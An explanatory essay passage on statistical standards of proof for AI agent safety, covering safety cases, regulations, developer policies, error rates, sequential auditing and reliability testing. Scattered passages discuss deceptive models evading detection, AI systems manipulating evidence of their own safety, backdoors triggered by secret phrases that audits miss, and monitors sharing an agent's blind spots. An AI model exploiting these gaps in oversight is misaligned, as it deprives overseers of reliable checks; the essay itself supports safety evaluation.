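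One reply is to scale the burden to the stakes, so that there is less testing and delay where mistakes would do little harm. An agent that drafts emails for a person to check could go on sale unless someone showed that it was doing harm. An agent that sends payments could need a tight margin, a 1% error rate and outside testers before release. For agents between these two, a developer could start with a few hundred users whose work is easy to restore, and use the results as evidence for a wider release.

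If the burden of proof scales with the stakes, someone has to decide how high the stakes are. Developers who are allowed to classify an agent as low-risk without evidence can avoid the burden altogether. A low-risk classification should therefore require evidence too, at least for agents with access to money, private records or other people's computers.

### Can a developer meet the burden?

Another objection is that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so a law that demanded one would amount to a ban on AI development. For this reason, some people who support putting the burden on developers prefer the term "burden of evidence". They expect that in practice a developer would report that it spent a certain amount on hiring people to attack the model and that they found no serious problems.

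The objection is about the standard of proof. Amodei acknowledges that risks can never be reduced to zero, and a rule that required zero risk would indeed be a ban. Approximate alignment is easier to show. In the earlier example with a 2-point margin, an agent that matches its reference had an 80% chance of passing with about 1,000 scenarios, which is an attainable number.

For rare catastrophes, though, no feasible number of scenarios would be enough, so developers have to combine test results with other evidence. Engineers call the result a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries where failures can kill people have followed.

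Anthropic's August risk report has this kind of structure. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe. To support its claim that the company has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the current models were trained, and alignment tests. The claims range in strength from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely". A reader can challenge each step separately, but these phrases do not amount to a standard of proof unless someone has decided how low each probability must be.

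Feakins and colleagues criticize the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far. In many of them, they argue, the reason given for calling a system safe is that its developer could not find anything wrong with it just before release. This keeps the old presumption that a system is safe until someone shows otherwise. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that tests are only part of the argument. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has already built.

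Catching a deceptive model means outwitting a capable system that is trying to avoid detection. It may be easier to train a model in a way that doesn't produce deception. If regulators accepted only behavioural tests as evidence, developers would have little reason to work on such training methods or document them. A good rule would let developers use evidence about training, but still require them to give reasons to believe that the training worked.

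Even with a reasonable standard, a sceptic can always ask for one more test. One solution is for the two sides to take turns producing evidence. The developer goes first, for example by passing a non-inferiority test on 2,500 scenarios with a margin fixed beforehand. A challenger must then produce specific evidence against the developer's claim. It would be enough to show that the scenarios contained almost no payments and that the agent had sent money to the wrong account in ten reproducible cases, but not to say that more testing might reveal a problem. The developer must then answer the challenger's evidence.

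Courts often pass the task of producing evidence between the parties in this way, but the party that loses if the matter remains unresolved stays the same. For a high-stakes agent, that party should be the developer. The arrangement also depends on the challenger having enough access to find specific flaws, because otherwise outsiders are again trying to prove danger with little information.

### What the European code requires

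The European Commission's code of practice for the most advanced models comes close to placing the full burden of proof on developers. Under Measure 4.1, developers who sign the code must explain in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally do this by defining tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

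The developer then compares the model with these criteria and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin must allow for the chance that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that testers missed some of its capabilities, or that users will get around the safeguards. Unlike a tolerance margin, it protects against errors in the assessment.

Measure 4.2 puts the burden of proof on developers, who may proceed "only" if they determine that the risks are acceptable. An inconclusive assessment does not meet that condition, so they have to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The rule covers continued development and use as well as release.

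The code is less strict about the standard of proof and who judges whether it has been met. The developer writes the criteria, picks a safety margin that is "appropriate" and decides whether the model passes. It must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, but it can do so as late as the day the model goes on the market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer sends an interim version with the justification without delay. This procedure does not require the developer to wait for approval. In that respect, the code resembles American drug law before 1962, except that it does not give the regulator 60 days to object.

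The code requires the developer to revisit its justification when new evidence arrives. The developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the justification has been seriously undermined. A serious incident can be grounds for an update, even if it involved a similar model rather than the developer's own. An outsider who documents an incident can therefore force the developer to make its case again, which is roughly how a shifting burden of proof should work.

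### What if careful developers lose to careless ones?

Anthropic once voluntarily took on a similar burden of proof, but has since dropped part of it because a developer that has to prove safety may fall behind rivals that don't.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was well below certain danger thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. To show this, Anthropic had to map the most likely threats and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its testers also had to try hard to draw out those skills, using versions of the model without the safety training that might hide them.

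If Anthropic was "unable to make the required showing", it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. If it could not show that those safeguards were good enough, it would restrict the model's release and hold back from training more capable ones. Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the danger either.

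That period began in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model crossed the weapons threshold, as it had done for earlier models, though it had not established that the model did cross it. It released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, including filters against dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that their models could help with biological weapons.

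In these cases, the developers bore the burden of proof, but when the evidence was inconclusive, they could still release the model under stricter conditions. This option makes the burden much easier to accept, provided that the extra safeguards address the danger in question. Filters on questions about viruses, for example, would do little to stop an agent from deleting files without permission.

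Version 2.2 set a separate requirement for misalignment. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic dropped this requirement when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, along with its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

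In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, recommends that any AI developer whose systems could plausibly sabotage important work make a "strong argument" that they will not do so in a way that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. At first the argument can be simple and rely on the models' limited abilities. Later it will probably need monitoring, restrictions on what the models can access, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive people.

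The recommended standard rises again when AI systems can do the work of a whole research team. By then, they may have produced much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic therefore recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and carefully checking whether the systems have manipulated that evidence.

Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. On sabotage, Anthropic promises to publish its assessment of the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation on sabotage too, but does not guarantee this.

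The policy does make firmer promises for two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay its work if necessary. If there is "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of their own, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, again delaying its work if necessary.

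These conditions set a burden of proof about competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and says it will then use its best judgement. Read literally, though, neither promise takes effect if the evidence about competitors is inconclusive. Williams and Freund explain that the older policy started from strict safeguards and allowed Anthropic to relax them if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The stricter rule therefore used to apply when there was doubt about rivals, whereas now the looser one does, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too.

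The old burden may have been lighter than it looked. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change from inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to do so. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy had the final say on whether the company had met its burden, and they still do. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but came to think that openly admitting the limits was better than retaining promises the company would not keep in practice.

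Competition is a good reason to doubt that developers will keep meeting a voluntary burden of proof. It is a poor argument against a legal burden, because if every developer in a country has to make the same showing, none of them gains an advantage by skipping it. Anthropic itself concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. Foreign rivals remain a problem for a national law. According to Stanton, Amodei would address this by combining domestic rules with strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

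Careful developers can also tolerate some delay. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also put off training its next model until January. A delay of about two months does not show that a company could tolerate a year's wait for conclusive evidence.

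### Do other companies and US laws require proof or disclosure?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a burden similar to Anthropic's old one. Before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, and they may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has included safety cases in its framework. Each company has thus accepted some duty to justify its decisions, but each decides for itself whether it has met that duty.

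American states have mostly chosen disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the state, based its principles on the motto "trust but verify". California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, lists the California law's main duties: large developers must publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk, which Williams and Freund describe as quarterly.

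New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish safety frameworks, and they must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a similar law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

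Duties like these require developers to produce evidence, but a developer that publishes a framework, follows it and honestly reports that its tests were inconclusive can still release the model. The laws are still useful because outsiders need this information to challenge a developer's claims. California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the state has to prove the violation, and a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

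The federal government has acted more forcefully and less predictably. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models based on "unspecified criteria". Developers are therefore worse off than a drug company applying to the FDA, because their models can be blocked without their knowing what they had to show. The public also can't tell whether the models that are released have met any standard.

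Amodei has proposed a more orderly system. As Stanton describes it, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would have to test advanced models for several dangers, including loss of control. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that presented an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a well-defined procedure. That procedure could settle how strong the evidence must be, but the final wording of the law would determine who loses if the tests are inconclusive. If the government may block a model that "presents an unacceptable risk", it will probably have to show that the risk exists, and an inconclusive test will favour release. If a developer may release a model only after showing that the risk is acceptable, an inconclusive test will prevent release.

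## Which mistakes matter most, and how are they kept rare?

Someone has to decide how often a test may give a wrong answer, regardless of who loses when the result is inconclusive. Most of the examples so far allow up to a 5% chance of false assurance, which means passing an agent that is outside the margin.

That figure is a convention. The statistician Ronald Fisher set it out in 1925, and *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* quotes him as saying only that a limit of 1 in 20 was "convenient". Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who introduced the two types of error, never recommended a fixed threshold. According to *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, they thought the error rates "must be left to the investigator". US drug regulators have their own convention. FDA guidance quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes 2.5% as the accepted limit on the chance of wrongly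 concluding that a drug works.

### Weighing the costs

Evaluators can do better than a convention if they compare what each error would cost. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the agent is outside the margin. Let C_a be the cost of false assurance and C_r the cost of false rejection. Accepting the agent has an expected cost of p × C_a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_r. Accepting is cheaper when

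$$p\,C_a < (1-p)\,C_r, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p < \frac{C_r}{C_a + C_r}.$$

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) applies the same reasoning to a skater who wonders whether the ice on a lake will hold. If getting wet is exactly as bad as skating is good, the threshold is a 50% chance of thin ice, so a skater who puts the chance at 20% should go ahead.

Suppose a hospital is considering an agent that handles patient records. Using an agent outside the margin would cost $99 million in leaks and repairs, and rejecting a good one would cost $1 million in lost savings. False assurance is 99 times as costly as wrongly rejecting a good agent, so the threshold for accepting the agent is a 1/(99 + 1), or 1%, probability that it is outside the margin. If that probability were 5%, accepting the agent would cost $4.95 million on average and rejecting it $0.95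 million.

Rough estimates of the harms can be enough. If false assurance is between 50 and 200 times as harmful as false rejection, the threshold is between about 2% and 0.5%, so 5% is too lax. False rejection often causes only a delay, because the developer can collect more data and try again.

This threshold applies to the probability that a particular agent is bad, not to α, the test's Type I error rate. But how serious each error is can also guide the choice of α. In *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) choose the α that minimises the average of the Type I and Type II error rates, weighted by how serious each error is and how likely each hypothesis is to be true.

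The earlier non-inferiority test had 2,500 scenarios, a margin of 2 points and a discordance rate of 6.6%. Suppose an agent is equally likely to match the reference or to be exactly 2 points worse. If the two errors are equally bad, the best α is about 2.6%, and the test also rejects 2.6% of the agents that match the reference. If false assurance is 99 times as bad as rejecting a matching agent, the best α is about 0.09%, and the test rejects 22% of matching agents. The new agent in that example was 2.7 standard errors inside the margin, so it would pass in the first case, which requires 1.9, but fail in the second, which requires 3.1.

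A lower α can lead to more errors overall. In an example from *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, a guide to software for choosing error rates, the null hypothesis is true in half of 2,000 studies. With an α of 5% and 80% power, researchers make 250 errors in total. Raising α to 10% without collecting more data reduces the total to 222, because they miss far fewer real effects.

Mudge and colleagues would treat the two errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to. An agent's potential to do irreversible harm is such a reason. When people can't agree on how serious each error is, *Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) proposes testing at several significance levels and reporting the result at each, so that people who weigh the errors differently can use the level that suits them.

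### Is choosing an error rate a value judgement?

Statistics alone cannot supply the right error rate if that rate depends on how bad the mistakes are. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made this point about science in general. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

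*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies the argument to studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A strict significance level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm, so regulators may protect the public too little. A lax level has the opposite effect and may burden industry needlessly. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

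Douglas also finds value judgements in how scientists classify the data. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The last time, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. An expert who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers.

People who grade an agent's transcripts must decide how to treat borderline actions. If they excuse all of them, and the new agent takes more of them than the reference does, the new agent will look closer to the reference than it is. Graders should fix a rule for borderline cases before they start, and it would help to report how the result changes under the opposite rule.

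Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. The same evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might justify giving it to monkeys but not to children, and no one can tell from the hypothesis which use is planned.

Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so has still judged some evidence good enough. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability amounts to accepting a hypothesis about it. Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists make many risky choices before they report anything, and the people who use the result never see those choices.

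Jeffrey's division of labour partly works for AI. An outside evaluator can publish the data, the grading rules and the confidence interval without deciding whether the agent is good enough. But whoever releases the agent needs a cutoff, and should not set it alone. Most of the harm from a false rejection falls on the developer, while much of the harm from false assurance falls on customers and the public. A developer who sets the cutoff alone is therefore likely to accept too high a rate of false assurance.

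### How many of the agents that pass are bad?

α is the share of bad agents that pass the test, so an α of 5% does not mean that 95% of the agents that pass are good. To work out what share of passing agents are good, evaluators also need the power of the test and the share of all tested agents that are good.

Colquhoun does this calculation for ordinary significance tests in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014), and it works the same way here. An example is a test of 1,000 agents with an α of 5% and 80% power.

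| Good agents | Good agents that pass | Bad agents that pass | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 720 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |

If g is the share of agents that are good, the general formula is

$$\text{share of passes that are wrong} = \frac{\alpha\,(1-g)}{\alpha\,(1-g) + \text{power}\times g}.$$

Weak tests increase the share of passes that are wrong. If half of the agents are good, but good agents pass only 20% of the time and bad agents pass 5% of the time, one pass in five is wrong.

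*A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* disputes Colquhoun's assumption that only a tenth of the hypotheses scientists test are right. It calculates that the share of wrong results falls to 5% if about 55% of the hypotheses are right. Nobody knows what share of the AI agents submitted for testing are approximately aligned. The share is probably high for a developer who tests only modest updates to a well-behaved model, and lower for one who trains agents in new ways and submits whatever comes out.

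The table also assumes that every bad agent is exactly at the margin, where it is easiest to pass by luck. In a non-inferiority test with 1,021 scenarios and a 2-point margin, an agent 3 points worse would pass only about 0.2% of the time. If most bad agents are far outside the margin, fewer passes will be wrong than the table shows.

The formula connects α to the cost threshold. Suppose the hospital wants at most 1% of passes to be wrong, and keeps the power at 80%. If half of the agents it considers are good, α has to be about 0.8%, and the number of scenarios rises from 1,021 to about 1,740. If only a tenth are good, α has to be about 0.09%, and the test needs about 2,590 scenarios.

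### Reporting the probability directly

The cost rule depends on the probability that this agent is outside the margin, so evaluators could use Bayesian statistics to calculate that probability instead of a p-value. They start with a prior, which describes how likely they think each possible difference is before the test. They then give more weight to the differences that fit the data well and less to those that fit badly, which produces a new set of probabilities called the posterior. The total posterior probability inside the margin is the probability that the agent is close enough.

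The answer depends on the prior. The table shows three priors applied to the same 2,500 scenarios, on which the new agent's failure rate was 0.6 points higher. The last two priors are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Belief before the test | Probability that the agent is at least 2 points worse |
|---|---|
| Every difference is equally likely | 0.3% |
| The agent is probably about 2 points worse | 0.8% |
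| The agent is probably about 3 points worse | 2.5% |

At the hospital's 1% threshold, the agent is acceptable under the first two priors but not the third. The 0.3% figure equals the p-value from the non-inferiority test only because that prior treats all differences as equally likely.

More data makes the choice of prior less important. With 10,000 scenarios and the same failure rates, the probability is below one in a million under all three priors.

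A developer could choose a prior that favours its agent, just as it could choose a generous margin. Evaluators should fix the prior before testing and also report the result under a more sceptical one. The probability still depends on whether the scenarios resemble the agent's real work, and someone must still choose a cutoff. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* notes that Bayesian researchers have proposed thresholds, but as guides to interpretation rather than pass marks. Bayesian methods do not by themselves cap how often a bad agent passes. A regulator who wants that cap can require both calculations.

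### When an agent must pass every test

A developer will usually test many kinds of behaviour. This does not make false assurance more likely if the agent has to pass every test, for the same reason that the two halves of an equivalence test need no correction. An agent that is bad in even one respect still has to pass the test for that behaviour, and it will do so at most 5% of the time. The FDA likewise lists drug trials that must succeed on every main outcome among the cases where the error rate does not rise or needs no statistical adjustment.

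False rejection does become more likely. Suppose there are 20 behaviours and each test has 90% power. If the results are independent, a good agent passes all of them with probability

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

So 88% of good agents fail. To restore 90% overall power, each test needs about 99.5% power, which takes roughly twice as many scenarios per behaviour. The problem is smaller if the test results are positively correlated.

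Each test should keep its own strict error rate, even when an agent must pass several tests. With two behaviours, loosening α to 22% on each test would still give an agent that is bad at both only about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. But an agent that is bad at one and excellent at the other could pass up to 22% of the time. Evaluators need to catch such agents, for example one that never lies but often deletes files.

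### When a developer can pick the best attempt

The danger reverses when one success is enough. During training, developers save versions of a model called checkpoints. Suppose a developer tests 20 of them and may release any that passes. If all 20 are exactly at the margin and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If the results for different checkpoints were independent, the 5% error rate would rise to 64%. Checkpoints from the same training run tend to behave alike, so the real figure would usually be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

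The winning checkpoint also looks better than it is. If 20 independent checkpoints are all truly 2 points worse, and each is tested on 2,500 scenarios with the usual discordance rate, the best of them would appear only about 1 point worse.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of attempts, so each of the 20 checkpoints has to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, no matter how the results are related. With 80% power, each test needs a little over twice as many scenarios as it would at 5%.

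Holm's method is less strict. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *NOLLI*, which compares English and Korean puzzles, uses this method for equivalence tests on 12 models. The correction lets the researchers make a separate claim about each model. They would not have needed it for the single claim that all 12 were equivalent.

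A fresh test set is often more efficient. The developer uses one set of scenarios to choose the best checkpoint, then tests only that checkpoint on scenarios that played no part in the choice. The usual 5% threshold applies because there is only one attempt on the new set. If the agent fails and the developer adjusts it, those scenarios are no longer fresh for a retest.

Both remedies depend on knowing how many attempts there were. Preregistration helps with this by requiring the developer to publish, before testing, which version it will test, where the scenarios come from, the margin, the error rate and when testing will stop. The FDA similarly wants the statistical analysis plan for a drug trial written in advance, and says researchers should generally not base firm conclusions on exploratory outcomes. AI developers can run a private evaluation in an afternoon, so a published plan is more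 convincing if outsiders can also inspect a log of every run.

### Checking an agent again and again

Testing may also continue after release, because developers keep updating their models. If an evaluator repeats an ordinary test after each batch of data and stops at the first significant result, each repeat adds another chance of a false positive. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this problem however many times the evaluator checks the results. It is meant for a company that keeps training a model, or for a regulator checking whether a model still behaves like the certified version.

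The test compares a baseline model with the current one. It works like a series of bets:

1. The auditor gives both models the same prompt and scores each reply between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is.
2. A small neural network, trained only on earlier replies, converts each score into a number that should be higher for the baseline than for the current model. Call these numbers φ(b) and φ(b′).
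3. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

4. If the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%, the auditor raises an alarm. Otherwise the network learns from the new replies and the auditor tries another prompt.

Suppose ε is 0 and the network has learned to score mild replies 0.2 and toxic ones −0.2. If the baseline gives a mild reply and the current model gives a toxic one, the stake is multiplied by 1.4. Nine such prompts in a row would raise the stake above 20. If the baseline gives the toxic reply and the current model gives the mild one, the stake is multiplied by 0.6.

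The tolerance ε is the largest change the auditor is willing to ignore. Richter and colleagues measure change by the largest gap in average output that any permitted network could find between the two models. If that gap is at most ε, the stake grows on average by a factor of at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1. Because the stake cannot grow on average, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the auditor looks. If the gap is larger than ε, the test will eventually raise an alarm, provided the network learns well enough.

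Richter and colleagues tested what happens without this protection by repeating a standard test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000. They compared each of three models with itself, so any alarm was false. In 24 runs per model, the standard test raised a false alarm in two runs (8.3%) for each of two models and in none for the third. Their own test raised a false alarm in one run (4.2%) for one model and in none for the others. Because the experiment had so few runs and produced only four false alarms against one, the mathematical proof is much better evidence.

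The experiments give more evidence about how quickly the test detects real changes. Richter and colleagues took small versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral and trained away their safety behaviour, saving ten checkpoints of each. When set to tolerate no change and given up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect checkpoints that had changed more.

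They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, which made its replies more toxic on average. To set a strict tolerance, they measured how much the original model's behaviour changed when they altered its sampling settings, which control the randomness and length of its replies. This gave an ε of 0.0038, and the test detected all five retrained models every time. As they raised ε towards 0.076, the distance between the original model and a version trained to refuse less, the test mostly stopped detecting them.

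Their translation experiments show how much the tolerance, ε, matters. They set ε to the change caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. For the small Llama model, ε was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from a better translator, Aya-23-8B, within 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. For a larger Llama model, the examples caused a much bigger change, so ε was 0.0604. The test did not distinguish this model from a larger Aya model in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was about 55% higher.

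An auditor may find it hard to choose ε, because it has no direct meaning in terms of harm and because the estimated distance for the more heavily altered Llama checkpoints kept rising as Richter and colleagues used more data. The test can miss rare changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. It also requires a reliable score for the behaviour, which is hard to obtain for deception. An auditor who wants separate tolerances for several behaviours has to run several tests, and Richter and colleagues suggest a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms.

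This test reverses the burden of proof used in an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the model has changed by no more than ε, so the 5% limit applies to false alarms, which are usually the less harmful mistake. The test does not limit the chance of missing a real change after a given number of prompts. An auditor who stops after 50 prompts will probably get no alarm even if the model has become much worse, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the model is still close to the baseline.

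The same betting method can work with the burden reversed. Let x be 1 if only the new agent fails a scenario, −1 if only the reference fails, and 0 otherwise. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluators can start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each scenario by

$$1 + 0.3\,(0.02 - x).$$

If the agent is really 2 or more points worse than the reference, this factor averages at most 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence that the agent is close enough. An agent that matches the reference, with a discordance rate of 6.6%, would need roughly 1,030 scenarios on average to reach 20. The evaluators can check the stake as often as they like, but they presume that the agent is unacceptably worse until the stake reaches 20.

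## How much testing does the claim need?

About a thousand scenarios can be enough to show that an agent is less than 2 percentage points worse than its reference. For the worst actions, such as wiping a company's database, the highest tolerable rate may be one in a million or lower, and evaluators may never see a failure. They then need to know how low a failure rate they can infer from tests without any failures.

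### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To keep false assurance to 5%, evaluators look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

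If an agent has no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and it is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

The table compares the testing with a deployment in which agents take 10 million actions a day.

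| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures at that rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 10 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 1 every 10 days |

The last column gives the expected number of failures, which is the number of actions multiplied by the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends. Ten million actions a day is a modest assumption, since people already query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 produced tens of thousands of transcripts. Even if all of them had been independent and free of failures, they would have supported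 an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 10,000.

To show that a deployment will cause fewer than one failure on average, evaluators need about three times as many failure-free tests as the deployment has actions. No developer can run that many tests before a large release.

An agent's true failure rate also has to be far below the limit for the agent to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is half that, the agent will get through 29,956 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance, its true rate has to be about 1 in 134,000. Evaluators could allow one failure, but they would then need about 47,400 tests and would have to decide this before testing starts. If they add the extra tests only after seeing a failure, the chance of false assurance rises from 5% to almost 8%. If graders catch only half of the failures, the upper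 bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

### What aircraft engineers concluded

Engineers who build software for aircraft faced this problem decades ago. Regulators and customers wanted the chance of failure on a flight of 1 to 10 hours to be between one in 10 million and one in a billion. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testing for this would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight fails about once every 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

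AI developers can run thousands of copies of an agent cheaply, while aircraft engineers could rarely afford more than ten copies of their systems. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. An agent that makes a few important decisions a year might qualify. But many agent tasks take minutes or hours, and someone has to write each scenario and check the result, which can take longer than running the test.

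One popular shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

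An AI developer who does the same multiplication for an agent and a monitor that checks its actions may underestimate the risk. If the agent misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses one bad action in 1,000, multiplying gives a combined rate of one in a million. But a monitor built on a similar model may have the same blind spots, and the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Testing may not expose the mistake. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, so a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

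Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 about the limits of testing software that needs extreme reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them alongside an international safety standard that calls such reliability very difficult to demonstrate by testing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". This is because, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, then after n clean tests the chance that the next n will also be clean is only about 50%.

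### What prior confidence can add

Evaluators usually know things about a system beyond its test record, such as how its developers built it. Conservative Bayesian methods use this knowledge without requiring a full prior over failure rates. The evaluators commit to one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The calculation then uses the prior least favourable to the agent among those that fit this belief.

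Suppose they want to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. After n clean tests, the probability that the agent is over the limit is at most

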